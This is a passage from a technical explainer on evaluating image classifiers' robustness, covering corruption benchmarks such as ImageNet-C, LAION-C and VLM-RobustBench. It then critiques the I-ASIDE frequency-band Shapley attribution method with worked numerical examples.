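The two models have the same score but opposite weaknesses. The score is also easy to mistake for an error rate. Both models score 65, but model A mislabels 54.5% of the images on average and model B 56%. On the real benchmark, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 and an average error of about 61%.

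A model with few errors on clean images tends to have a low mCE even if corruptions hurt it badly. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version, which subtracts the clean error first:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c(f)=\frac{\bar E_c(f)-E_{\text{clean}}(f)}{\bar E_c(\text{AlexNet})-E_{\text{clean}}(\text{AlexNet})}.$$

Suppose AlexNet mislabels 40% of clean images and models A and B each mislabel 24%. Model A then scores 21/50 = 42% on noise and 40/40 = 100% on fog, an average of 71%. Model B scores 96% on noise and 40% on fog, an average of 68%. The two models no longer tie, but only because this version weights the two corruptions differently.

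The relative score can be misleading unless it is reported with the clean error. A program that guesses at random among 1,000 classes is wrong on 99.9% of images with or without fog, so its relative score is 0, far better than any real network's.

### What the benchmark does well

ImageNet-C can show differences between models that perform similarly on clean images. These are some of the original results for networks trained only on clean ImageNet images.

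| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell by almost half and mCE fell by 23 points, but the relative score rose slightly. Most of the apparent gain in robustness therefore came from better accuracy on clean images. DenseNet-121 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images but has a lower mCE, so its advantage cannot come from accuracy alone.

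The benchmark can also reveal when a method does harm. When Hendrycks and Dietterich applied a noise-removing filter to each image before classifying it, ResNet-50's mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They suspect that the filter slightly blurred images without noise, which cancelled the gains on noisy ones. Testing only on noisy images might not have revealed this problem.

The 15 corruption errors are more useful for diagnosis than their average. SqueezeNet, a network designed to be small, has an mCE of 104.4, close to AlexNet's, and a slightly lower clean error. But its corruption error for JPEG compression is 134, so it mislabels about 81% of compressed images, compared with AlexNet's 61%. An engineer planning to run SqueezeNet on compressed photographs could not learn this from its clean error or mCE.

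### Averages, reference models and weights

Models A and B are realistic, since training on noise improves accuracy on noisy images and often lowers it in fog. The average over strengths can mislead in the same way. A model that mislabels 20% of images at the first four strengths and 80% at the fifth has an average error of 32%, the same as a model that mislabels 32% at every strength. The first model would be better for light haze but worse for a blizzard.

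The choice of reference model, or baseline, can also change which model ranks higher. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that "any baseline will do", even one that is always wrong, in which case the score is just the average error. With that baseline, model A scores 54.5 and model B scores 56, so A ranks higher because lower scores are better. With a baseline that mislabels 90% of noisy images and 50% of foggy ones, A scores 89 and B scores 80, so B ranks higher.

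Researchers also use other references. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) divides by the errors of a ResNet-18 and averages over 19 corruptions, the usual 15 plus the four extra types. As it notes, the choice of reference cannot change how models rank on any single corruption, but the example shows that it can change how they rank on average. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) lets users choose both the baseline and the list of corruptions to suit a particular field. Two scores called "mCE" may therefore not be comparable.

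Dividing by AlexNet's errors also weights corruptions by AlexNet's performance rather than by their practical importance. One extra percentage point of error on brightened images raises the mCE 1.6 times as much as one extra point on images with impulse noise, because AlexNet makes fewer errors on brightened images. After the division, all corruptions get equal weight in the average. Hendrycks and Dietterich's formal definition of corruption robustness instead weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the world, but those frequencies are unknown and depend on the use, since fog matters much more for driving than for microscopy.

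Small differences between published scores may come from how the images were prepared rather than from the models. The standard ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has some compression damage. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) points out that research groups have used slightly different procedures to prepare the images.

### Which corruptions are on the list

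Developers are not allowed to train a model on the test corruptions, but they can train it on other altered images (data augmentation), some of which look much like the test images. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, give the example of motion blur. Overlaying several shifted copies of a picture makes it look blurred, and CIFAR-10 models trained on such images did much better on motion blur, although they never trained on motion blur itself.

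To measure this kind of resemblance, they described each image change $t$ by its average effect on a network's internal numbers $g(x)$, taken from the layer just before the class scores:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[g(t(x))-g(x)\big].$$

The distance between a training method and a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average $f$ to the closest of 100,000 changes sampled from the training method. It uses the closest sample instead of the average because a few similar examples seem to be enough for a network to learn to handle a corruption. A network trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur kept a low error on impulse noise until the share of training images with impulse noise was almost zero.

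Mintun and colleagues took nine simple image changes, such as shifts and colour alterations, and trained a CIFAR-10 network with each of the 512 possible combinations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, networks whose training images were closer to the corruption made fewer errors on it, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Closeness predicted errors poorly for brightness, perhaps because brightness already varies a lot from picture to picture.

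They then built ImageNet-C-bar, a benchmark of unfamiliar corruptions. They chose the ten corruptions least similar to ImageNet-C from 30 new image filters and types of noise, and set their strengths so that the two benchmarks would be about equally hard for a network with ordinary training. They fixed this procedure before looking at how any special training method performed. The table shows plain error rates, in percent, for ResNet-50. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images.

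| Training method | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, new corruptions | Gain over ordinary training, ImageNet-C | Gain, new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix score almost the same on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix keeps more than half of its gain, while Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of its own. Patch Gaussian seems to have made the network more robust only to noise and corruptions that resemble it. If it had stopped the network from using fragile features in general, the gain should have carried over to the new corruptions.

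The new corruptions do not seem to be harder for good models in general. Mintun and colleagues tested five strong models that do not depend mainly on augmentation. Three did better on the new set, by 2.3 to 3.4 points, and two did worse, by 1.1 points or less. The resemblance between training and test images is therefore a more likely cause than general difficulty, but it doesn't explain everything. Training on pictures repainted in the style of artworks also lost part of its gain, although those pictures do not look like any of the ImageNet-C corruptions.

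Scores on the new benchmark also depend on which corruptions it includes. Without two of its ten corruptions (a type of noise and a checkerboard pattern), AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% for ordinary training. Mintun and colleagues suggest treating corruptions like any other data and holding some back for a final test.

### Recent scores and familiar corruptions

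ImageNet-C scores have improved greatly since 2019. *DINOv3* (2025) compares large pretrained models by training a linear classifier on top of each one, and the table shows four of them. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects, and ObjectNet contains deliberately difficult photographs of everyday objects. PEcore and SigLIP 2 learned to match pictures with text, while the two DINO models learned from pictures alone.

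| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C (lower is better) | ImageNet-R accuracy (%) | ObjectNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 19.6 | 91.1 | 79.0 |
| PEcore | 89.3 | 22.7 | 92.2 | 80.2 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 24.1 | 81.1 | 66.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 30.0 | 92.2 | 78.6 |

DINOv3's 19.6 was the lowest score in the August 2025 comparison, though newer models may well have beaten it. If the 19.6 is an mCE, the average error is roughly 15%, and if it is a plain error rate, the average is about 20%. Either is far below ResNet-50's 61% and not very far above DINOv3's clean error of 11.6%.

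These scores show that large models now classify most corrupted ImageNet pictures correctly, but not that they are robust in general. DINOv2 beats SigLIP 2 by six points on ImageNet-C but trails it by 11 to 12 points on artistic versions and difficult photographs. The models also differ in size, training data and training method, so the comparison can't show which of these causes the differences in score.

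A low score is also harder to interpret for models trained on pictures from the web. The corruptions in ImageNet-C were unfamiliar to networks that had seen only clean ImageNet photographs, but the web is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C therefore no longer measures how models handle unfamiliar images.

They offer three kinds of evidence. Simple searches of LAION, a huge collection of web images with captions, turned up pictures resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions. Large models all scored well on ImageNet-C, but their scores varied widely on a new set of stranger distortions. LAION was also closer to ImageNet-C (about 40) than to the new set (about 70) on a standard measure of the distance between image collections.

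This evidence is indirect. A test can be harder without being less familiar, and a stronger distortion would probably increase the measured distance whether or not the web contained examples of it. The best check would be to train the same model twice, once on web pictures and once on the same pictures with the blurred and noisy ones removed. Still, it is hard to dispute that web-trained models have had blurred and compressed images in their training data.

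The new set, also called LAION-C, has six artificial distortions, each at five strengths:

- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each of which is another photograph of a similar colour.
- Vertical lines redraws it as short coloured strokes.
- Glitched shifts blocks of the picture sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.
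- Geometric shapes covers the picture with circles, stars and squares.
- Stickers covers it with small pieces of other photographs.

Li, Klein and colleagues applied them to 273 images from each of 16 broad classes, such as "dog" and "boat", producing 131,040 test images. The broad classes let the researchers run the same test on people. In a darkened laboratory, 19 students looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would give about 6%.

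| Distortion | EVA-G (best model) | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50 | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 28.0 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines | 53.6 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 18.8 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | 70.8 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 20.8 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Checkerboard | 97.2 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 23.4 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Shapes | 81.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 21.2 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
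| Stickers | 53.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 7.0 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| All six | 67.5 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 19.9 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

EVA-G, a large vision transformer, beat the best people by 12 points overall. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" score combines the scores of different people. The overall figure again hides opposite results on different distortions. The best people beat EVA-G on mosaics, lines and glitches, and EVA-G won by wide margins on the other three. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are general-purpose models from 2024 that their makers have long since replaced.

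To test whether the strongest distortions leave anything to recognise, Li, Klein and colleagues trained another large vision transformer on pictures with these same distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, so most of the images still contain enough information to identify the class.

A high score on LAION-C does not mean that a model uses the features people use. At the greatest strength, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li, Klein and colleagues suspect that models then rely on what remains of the background. They also measured whether models and people fail on the same pictures, using

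$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. A value of 1 means identical patterns of error and 0 means no more agreement than chance. No model scored much above 0.4.

ImageNet-C still has some use now that LAION-C exists. Across 40 models, the two benchmarks' rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.66, which means they put roughly five out of six pairs of models in the same order.

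### Models that answer questions about pictures

Researchers have applied the same approach to multimodal models, which take a picture and a question and reply in words. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026), for example, adapts the ImageNet-C corruptions into a fixed test for these models. The largest recent study, *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), tested 11 open models with 49 types of image change in 133 settings. It used 869 questions from MMBench, which mostly require looking at the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which require more expert knowledge and reasoning.

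How bad a picture looked to a person was a poor guide to how much the models' accuracy fell. On MMBench, severe darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while the mildest frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down lowered it by 10.3 points, and enlarging or stretching the picture lowered it by up to 34. Saxena and colleagues suspect that changing a picture's layout disrupts the small patches these models divide it into, but they did not test this explanation. *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) also found that a stronger corruption is not always harder for a model. In its tests, one model's accuracy rose from 56.8% to 60.5% as overexposure became stronger.

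They also computed an mCE for nine of the models, using the least accurate model on each set of questions as the reference. Most of the 133 changes had little effect, so the mCE mainly measured how accurate the models were on unaltered pictures. InternVL3.5-14B ranked first on MMMU-Pro and seventh on MMBench in both mCE and clean accuracy, so its clean accuracy explains the difference in mCE rank more simply than robustness that depends on the task. The best mCE on MMBench was 62.9, for Qwen3-VL-30B, whose clean error was 63.3% of the reference model's.

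The average also hid some severe failures. For Qwen3-VL-30B, 88% of the mildest corruptions lowered the score by a point or less, but the worst single change lowered it by 29.4 points. Saxena and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the largest drop and the share of changes that cause a large drop.

Multimodal models add another complication, because they can answer some questions without seeing the picture. Saxena and colleagues measured this by removing the image. Accuracy fell by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so a corruption has much less to destroy on MMMU-Pro. They divide the drop caused by each corruption by the drop caused by removing the picture altogether:

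$$\text{Relative corruption error}=\frac{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{corrupted accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{accuracy without the picture}}.$$

A value of 100% means that the model did no better with the corrupted picture than with no picture. The ratio is unreliable when its denominator, the accuracy lost by removing the picture, is small. Qwen3-VL-4B averaged −6.8% on MMMU-Pro, as if corruption had helped it, and Saxena and colleagues take this as confirmation that it hardly uses the pictures. But removing the picture lowered that model's accuracy by only 7.1 points, so the apparent benefit was about half a point, or fewer than three questions out of 532, which is well within chance.

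### From where a model fails to why

Even a complete table of corruption errors does not show why a model fails. If a model fails in fog, the fog may have destroyed a fragile feature that the model relied on, or hidden the object so well that no feature would help. The model may also have usable features that it never learned to detect in fog. The mCE correlates with some estimates of which frequencies a model uses, but those estimates come from other experiments.

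*ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) labels what is unusual about each ordinary photograph in the ImageNet validation set, to help explain why models fail. Trained annotators compared each photograph with three typical pictures of the same class. They marked which of 16 factors made it different, such as pose, background, lighting, texture or an object in the way, and described the difference in words. The analysis mostly uses the one factor that best matches the description.

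A model's weakness on a factor is its error on the images with that factor, divided by its error on all images:

$$\text{Error ratio}=\frac{1-\text{accuracy on images with the factor}}{1-\text{accuracy on all images}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference. For a vision transformer with 84% accuracy, the ratios were a little over 2 for unusual texture, blocked objects and unusual subtypes of a class, such as a rare breed. The model mislabelled about a third of those images, compared with 16% overall. Its error rate was below 16% when the pose or brightness was unusual.

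This is more informative than a corruption score because it concerns ordinary photographs and identifies problems that a developer could act on. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues examined 2,200 models and found much the same weaknesses whatever the design or training method. They also trained ResNet-50 networks that differed only in random seed and in the strength of one type of augmentation. Randomly altering the colours made the networks more reliable on objects of unusual colour but less reliable on unusual poses. Because nothing else differed except the seed, this result shows that the augmentation caused the change, but it doesn't show what role the learned features played.

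The error ratios show only that a factor and an error tend to occur together. A model that misclassifies a shorn sheep, which differs from a typical sheep in texture, may have relied on the look of wool, but shorn sheep may also be rare in the training set or photographed in unusual places. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that the factors with the most model errors also had the most labeling mistakes in ImageNet, so some of the "errors" may be correct answers.

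Some factors also have little data. A blocked object was the main difference in just 80 of the 50,000 validation images, so if a model gets a third of those wrong, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. Only one person annotated each image. The typical pictures were those a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, so whether an image counts as unusual depends partly on that network.

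To find out whether the model relied on wool, someone would have to change only the wool in the picture and see whether the model's answer changed.

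## Attribution: how the contribution of each frequency band is computed

Attribution methods systematically remove parts of the input, record how the model's output changes, and divide the credit for its predictions among the parts. Many produce local explanations, which concern one image at a time, such as a map of the pixels that led a network to answer "sheep". A global explanation describes what a model relies on across a whole dataset. A model-agnostic method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so researchers can apply it to both a convolutional network and a vision transformer and compare the results.

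Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, proposed a global, model-agnostic method called SAGE. For a set $S$ of features, such as some of the pixel positions, they define the model's predictive power as the fall in its average loss when it can see those features:

$$v_f(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\varnothing,Y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S),Y)\big].$$

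Here $\ell$ is the loss, $Y$ is the correct label and $f_\varnothing$ is the model's average prediction. The prediction $f_S$ uses only the features in $S$ and averages over the values the others might take. SAGE uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, to divide the predictive power of the full set among the features.

For a network that classifies MNIST digits, SAGE gave high scores to pixels near the centre. To check the scores, Covert and colleagues retrained networks on thousands of subsets of pixels and compared each network's performance with the total score of the pixels it used. The correlation was 0.49 for SAGE, but three other simple methods had correlations within 0.005 of that. A method that removes one pixel at a time had a correlation of −0.45. It fails because neighbouring pixels can replace one another.

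To explain robustness, the method has to score features that differ in how well they survive a perturbation. A map of important pixels doesn't do this, because each pixel belongs both to a broad shape and to fine texture, and noise or an attack can change every pixel. Two networks could have the same map even if one used the outline of an animal and the other used the texture of its fur.

### Signal and noise at each frequency

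In *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024) score frequency bands instead of pixels. Their method, I-ASIDE, is based on the premise that low frequencies are robust features and high frequencies are non-robust ones.

Their argument uses the signal-to-noise ratio. Let $E_r(x)$ be the average squared strength of image $x$ at distance $r$ from the centre of the frequency grid, and let $\Delta x$ be the change that a perturbation makes. The ratio is

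$$\mathrm{SNR}(r)=\frac{E_r(x)}{E_r(\Delta x)}.$$

In photographs, $E_r(x)$ falls steeply as frequency rises, but white noise is equally strong at every frequency. Suppose a photograph has a squared strength of 10,000 at a low frequency and 1 at a high one, and the noise has 10 at both. The ratio of photograph to noise is then 1,000 at the low frequency and 0.1 at the high one, where the noise is much stronger than the photograph.

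Luo and colleagues measured the ratio for Gaussian blur, three types of noise and four adversarial attacks, with each perturbation set to a tenth of the image's energy. The ratio fell as frequency increased. Luo's doctoral thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2025), reprints these measurements.

They did not include fog or reduced contrast, the corruptions on which models that favour low frequencies tend to do badly. We can work out the ratio for reduced contrast directly, because the change is a scaled copy of the picture. Lowering the contrast to a fraction $c$ of its original level gives a ratio of $1/(1-c)^2$ at every frequency above zero, which is 4 when the contrast is halved. By this measure, all frequencies above zero are equally robust to reduced contrast.

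The ratio also measures only the size of a change, not how much information survives it. If a blur completely erases a frequency, the ratio there is 1 because the change is as strong as the original signal. Noise with the same ratio would leave part of the signal usable.

A training experiment also supports the premise. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three versions of STL-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One version kept all frequencies, one kept the lowest 30% of the range, and one kept the remaining 70%. In the last two, they replaced the missing frequencies with the same frequencies from randomly chosen training images. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its last row shows accuracy under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

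| Images | All frequencies | Low only | High only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 98.05 | 97.13 | 96.18 |
| Validation, clean | 96.10 | 98.80 | 56.70 |
| Validation, with noise | 92.60 | 98.00 | 26.70 |

Noise lowered the low-frequency network's accuracy by less than one point and the high-frequency network's by 30 points. The premise predicts this difference, although white noise is the easiest case for it. The low-frequency network was also the most accurate on clean images. At least for STL-10, this contradicts the paper's claim that low frequencies alone cannot give high accuracy. The claim fits harder tasks better. With a severe low-pass filter, the ImageNet models of Yin and colleagues were only a little over 30% accurate.

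### Eight bands and 256 versions of each picture

To apply I-ASIDE to a trained classifier, Luo and colleagues:

1. Transform each image into frequencies and lay them out on a grid with the lowest at the centre.
2. Divide the grid into eight square rings, from band 0 at the centre to band 7 at the edge.
3. For each of the $2^8=256$ possible combinations of bands, keep those bands, set the others to zero, and transform the result back into an image.
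4. Run the classifier on every filtered image and record the probability it gives to the correct label.
5. Average the logarithms of these probabilities over 200 images to find the value of each combination.
6. Compute the Shapley value of each band from the 256 values.
7. Normalise the eight Shapley values and, if a single number is needed, combine them into a score.

The procedure requires 51,200 filtered images per model, and each extra band doubles that number. The rings are square because the frequency grid is square, and circular rings near its edge would extend past it and have gaps. If the rings are equally wide, band 7 contains 15 times as many frequencies as band 0.

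Band 0 also includes the zero frequency, which sets the picture's average brightness. Any combination without band 0 therefore loses this brightness as well as the picture's broad shapes, so part of the credit band 0 receives may be for restoring normal brightness.

Others had already computed Shapley values for frequencies. *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data* (de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues, 2020) used them to compare standard and adversarially trained networks. *Rethinking and Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Chen, Ren and Yan, 2022) computed them for individual images. The three methods differ in what they divide among the frequencies and in how they remove a frequency.

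| Method | What receives a value | What is divided | Replacement for missing frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Mijolla and colleagues | Single frequencies on CIFAR-10, 25 bands on ImageNet | Probability of the correct label | The same frequencies from other images |
| Chen and colleagues | Single frequencies or patches of them, but not average brightness | Model's output for the correct label | Zero |
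| I-ASIDE | Eight bands | Logarithm of the probability of the correct label | Zero |

With 25 bands there are more than 33 million combinations, so de Mijolla and colleagues estimated the values from 10,000 random samples. Luo and colleagues list low resolution as a limitation of I-ASIDE, and similar sampling would be one way to overcome this.

### The value of a combination

Let $Q(y\mid x_S)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label $y$ when image $x$ contains only the bands in $S$. The value of the combination is

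$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(y\mid x_S)\big]-C,\qquad C=\mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(y\mid x_\varnothing)\big].$$

The constant $C$ is the average log-probability when no bands are left. When missing bands are set to zero, $x_\varnothing$ is the same blank picture for every photograph. Subtracting $C$ gives the empty combination a value of zero.

If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.001 for the blank picture and 0.5 for a filtered photograph, the gain is $\ln 500$, or about 6.2. The gain can be negative if the filtered photograph makes the classifier confident in a wrong label. The value therefore depends on the model's confidence as well as its accuracy, so two models that give every filtered photograph the same label can have different values.

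### Dividing the credit

Game theorists use the Shapley value to divide the earnings of a team among its players. Here the bands are the players. The Shapley value of band $i$ is the average amount that it adds to the combinations without it:

$$\psi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{1}{M}\binom{M-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $M$ is the number of bands and $|S|$ is the number already present. With eight bands, the sum has 128 terms. The weights give the same result as adding the bands one at a time in every possible order and averaging what band $i$ adds when its turn comes.

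Suppose there are only two bands. The low band alone is worth 4, the high band alone is worth 1, and the two together are worth 6.

| Order | Added by the low band | Added by the high band |
|---|---|---|
| Low, then high | 4 | 2 |
| High, then low | 5 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The Shapley values add up to 6. Together, the bands are worth one unit more than the sum of their separate values, and the rule splits that unit equally between them. A gain of 6 in the average logarithm corresponds to multiplying the probability of the correct label by about 400, and a gain of 4 corresponds to multiplying it by about 55.

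The calculation also works better than removing one band at a time when bands carry the same information. If two bands are each worth 4 alone and only 4 together, removing either one changes nothing and makes it appear unimportant, whereas each has a Shapley value of 2.

Luo and colleagues justify the rule by four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** The Shapley values add up to the value of all the bands together.
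- **Symmetry:** Two bands that add the same amount to every combination receive the same Shapley value.
- **Linearity:** If we add two value functions together, the Shapley values add too. Computing them for each image and then averaging therefore gives the same result as averaging first.
- **Dummy player:** A band that adds nothing to any combination receives zero.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four of I-ASIDE's axioms. These axioms ensure that a chosen quantity is divided fairly, but they don't specify which quantity to divide, and none of them refers to robustness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, makes a similar point about choosing features for a model. It cites counterexamples in which Shapley values satisfy the axioms but are unsuitable for feature selection because the quantity divided doesn't match that goal.

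Shapley values can also hide how bands work together. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model whose output is the product of three inputs. Each input is credited with a third of the output, whatever their values, although removing any one would reduce the output to zero. They argue that the problem is smaller for frequencies because a convolution treats an image as a sum of its frequencies. This holds for a single convolution, but a deep network alternates convolutions with non-linear steps, so it holds at best approximately for the whole network.

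### What the values say about information

Luo and colleagues relate $v$ to mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let $I_S$ be the mutual information between the filtered pictures and their labels. Then

$$I_S=D_S+H(Y)+v(S)+C.$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees a picture. $D_S$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities for a filtered picture and the model's probabilities. It is zero if the model predicts the label as well as the filtered picture allows, and larger if it does worse.

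Barring a coincidence, $v(S)$ equals the mutual information only if $D_S=0$ and $C=-H(Y)$. This means that the model must be optimal on filtered pictures, and the class probabilities it gives for the blank picture must match the class frequencies. Covert and colleagues prove the equality for SAGE when the model is optimal.

A real network can be far from this ideal. With 1,000 equally common classes, $H(Y)=\ln 1000$, about 6.9. Suppose a network is confident and usually wrong about the blank picture, so that $C=-9$, but is almost certain of the correct label for a complete photograph. The value of all the bands together is then about 9, which is more than the total information in the labels. The extra 2.1 comes from the network's poor guesses about the blank picture.

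It is therefore safer to read $v$ as a gain in log-probability than as an amount of information. *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness*, a 2025 conference summary by Luo and colleagues, nevertheless describes the Shapley value as an average gain in mutual information.

### The spectral importance distribution

To compare models, Luo and colleagues subtract the smallest Shapley value from all of them and divide the results by their sum:

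$$\bar\psi_i=\frac{\psi_i-\min_j\psi_j}{\sum_k\big(\psi_k-\min_j\psi_j\big)}.$$

These numbers are called the spectral importance distribution. They add up to 1, but they are not shares of the model's predictive power, as examples with two or three bands show.

| Shapley values | Share of the total (%) | Spectral importance distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 57, 29, 14 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |
| 13, 11, 10 | 38, 32, 29 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |
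| 4.5, 1.5 | 75, 25 | 1, 0 |
| 1.01, 1, 1 | 33.6, 33.2, 33.2 | 1, 0, 0 |

The first model relies on its lowest band four times as much as on its highest, and the second relies on all three bands about equally, yet both models get the same distribution. With two bands, the result is always (1, 0) or (0, 1) unless the values are equal. In the last row, a 1% difference between bands appears as complete reliance on one of them.

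One reason to subtract the smallest value is that doing so cancels the effect of the constant $C$. This constant affects a Shapley value only through the step from the blank picture to a single band, which has a weight of $1/M$ for every band. A network that does worse on the blank picture therefore has all its Shapley values raised by the same amount. With three bands, lowering $C$ by 27 would turn (4, 2, 1) into (13, 11, 10), which would change the raw shares even though the network treated every other picture as before.

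But the subtraction also removes any real contribution that all the bands share. The distribution shows only how far each band exceeds the weakest one, relative to the other bands, so the model may still use a band whose value is zero. Publishing the raw Shapley values and $C$ alongside the distribution would let readers see how much the subtraction removed.

The formula also conflicts with one of the reported results. Luo and colleagues found uniform distributions in networks with random weights, so they take $1/8$ per band as the baseline for a model with no preference. But the formula always gives at least one band zero, and with eight equal values it would divide zero by zero. The values plotted for untrained networks were presumably normalised differently.

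### One score for each model

The spectral robustness score reduces the distribution to a single number. Band $i$ has weight $0.75^i$, so the weights fall from 1 for band 0 to 0.13 for band 7. The score compares the weighted sum with what a uniform distribution would give. With eight bands, the published formula simplifies to

$$\text{score}=\frac{\big|\sum_{i=0}^{7}0.75^i\,\bar\psi_i-0.450\big|}{1.054}.$$

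The 0.450 is the average of the eight weights. Luo and colleagues intended the divisor to be the largest possible value of the numerator, so that scores would run from 0 to 1.

The next table gives the score of a model whose distribution puts everything on one band.

| Band | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
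| Score | 0.522 | 0.285 | 0.107 | 0.027 | 0.127 | 0.202 | 0.258 | 0.300 |

A high score is meant to indicate that a model relies on robust, low-frequency features, but the absolute value makes the score rise again towards the high bands. A model that relies entirely on band 7, which the method assumes is the least robust, would score 0.300. This is higher than the score of a model that relies entirely on band 1, and within the published range of about 0.20 to 0.36.

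Taking the absolute value probably did not affect the published rankings much, because Luo and colleagues describe networks trained on correct labels as relying more on low-frequency bands. It would matter for a model that relied mainly on fine texture.

No model can score more than about 0.52. The weighted sum cannot exceed 1, the weight of band 0, so the numerator is at most $1-0.450=0.550$. Luo and colleagues derived the divisor from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, but no distribution can reach the resulting upper bound, because its importance would have to be both spread in proportion to the weights and concentrated in a single band. The divisor is the same for every model, so this error does not change any ranking, but a score of 0.36 is much closer to the maximum than it looks. Dropping the absolute value and dividing by 0.550 would solve both problems.

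The flaw in the normalisation also affects the score. If a network's Shapley values are 1.01 for band 0 and 1 for each of the others, its normalised distribution is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and its score is the highest possible, although all the bands contribute almost equally.

Luo and colleagues chose the weight 0.75 because it gave the best correlation with robustness. The choice can change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose one model has an importance of 0.6 on band 0 and 0.4 on band 7, and another has all its importance on band 1. Their weighted sums are 0.65 and 0.75 with the published weights, but 0.60 and 0.50 if each weight is half the previous one. A correlation between the score and robustness is therefore partly a result of tuning. A fair test would be to choose the weight using some models and measure the correlation on others.

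### Pictures with missing frequencies

All these numbers are computed from the classifier's outputs on filtered images. As in the simpler filtering tests, some of the effect of removing a band may come from the image's unfamiliar appearance, and Shapley values do not correct for this.

Covert and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for SAGE. Ideally, they would replace missing features with values plausible given the remaining features, so that the model receives only realistic inputs. Cruder replacements can exaggerate how much a model depends on a feature. In practice, they draw the missing values without regard to the remaining ones, which can also produce impossible pictures, and they call this undesirable.

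Luo and colleagues tried three ways of filling the missing bands: zeros, random noise, and the same frequencies from another image. The resulting distributions for a ResNet-18 and an EfficientNet were similar, so they used zeros for simplicity. The similarity makes it less likely that the results depend on one type of artefact. But all three methods produce unnatural pictures, so they could share a bias.

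The choice of filling also slightly changes what a band's value measures. A band of zeros contains no evidence about the label, but a band taken from a picture of a truck may contain evidence for "truck". The value then includes the benefit of removing that misleading evidence.

The sample of 200 images is small, since it leaves out at least 800 of the dataset's 1,000 classes. Luo and colleagues justify the sample size by showing that their estimate of the distribution changes very little as they add images. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each new image has less influence on an average that already includes many others.

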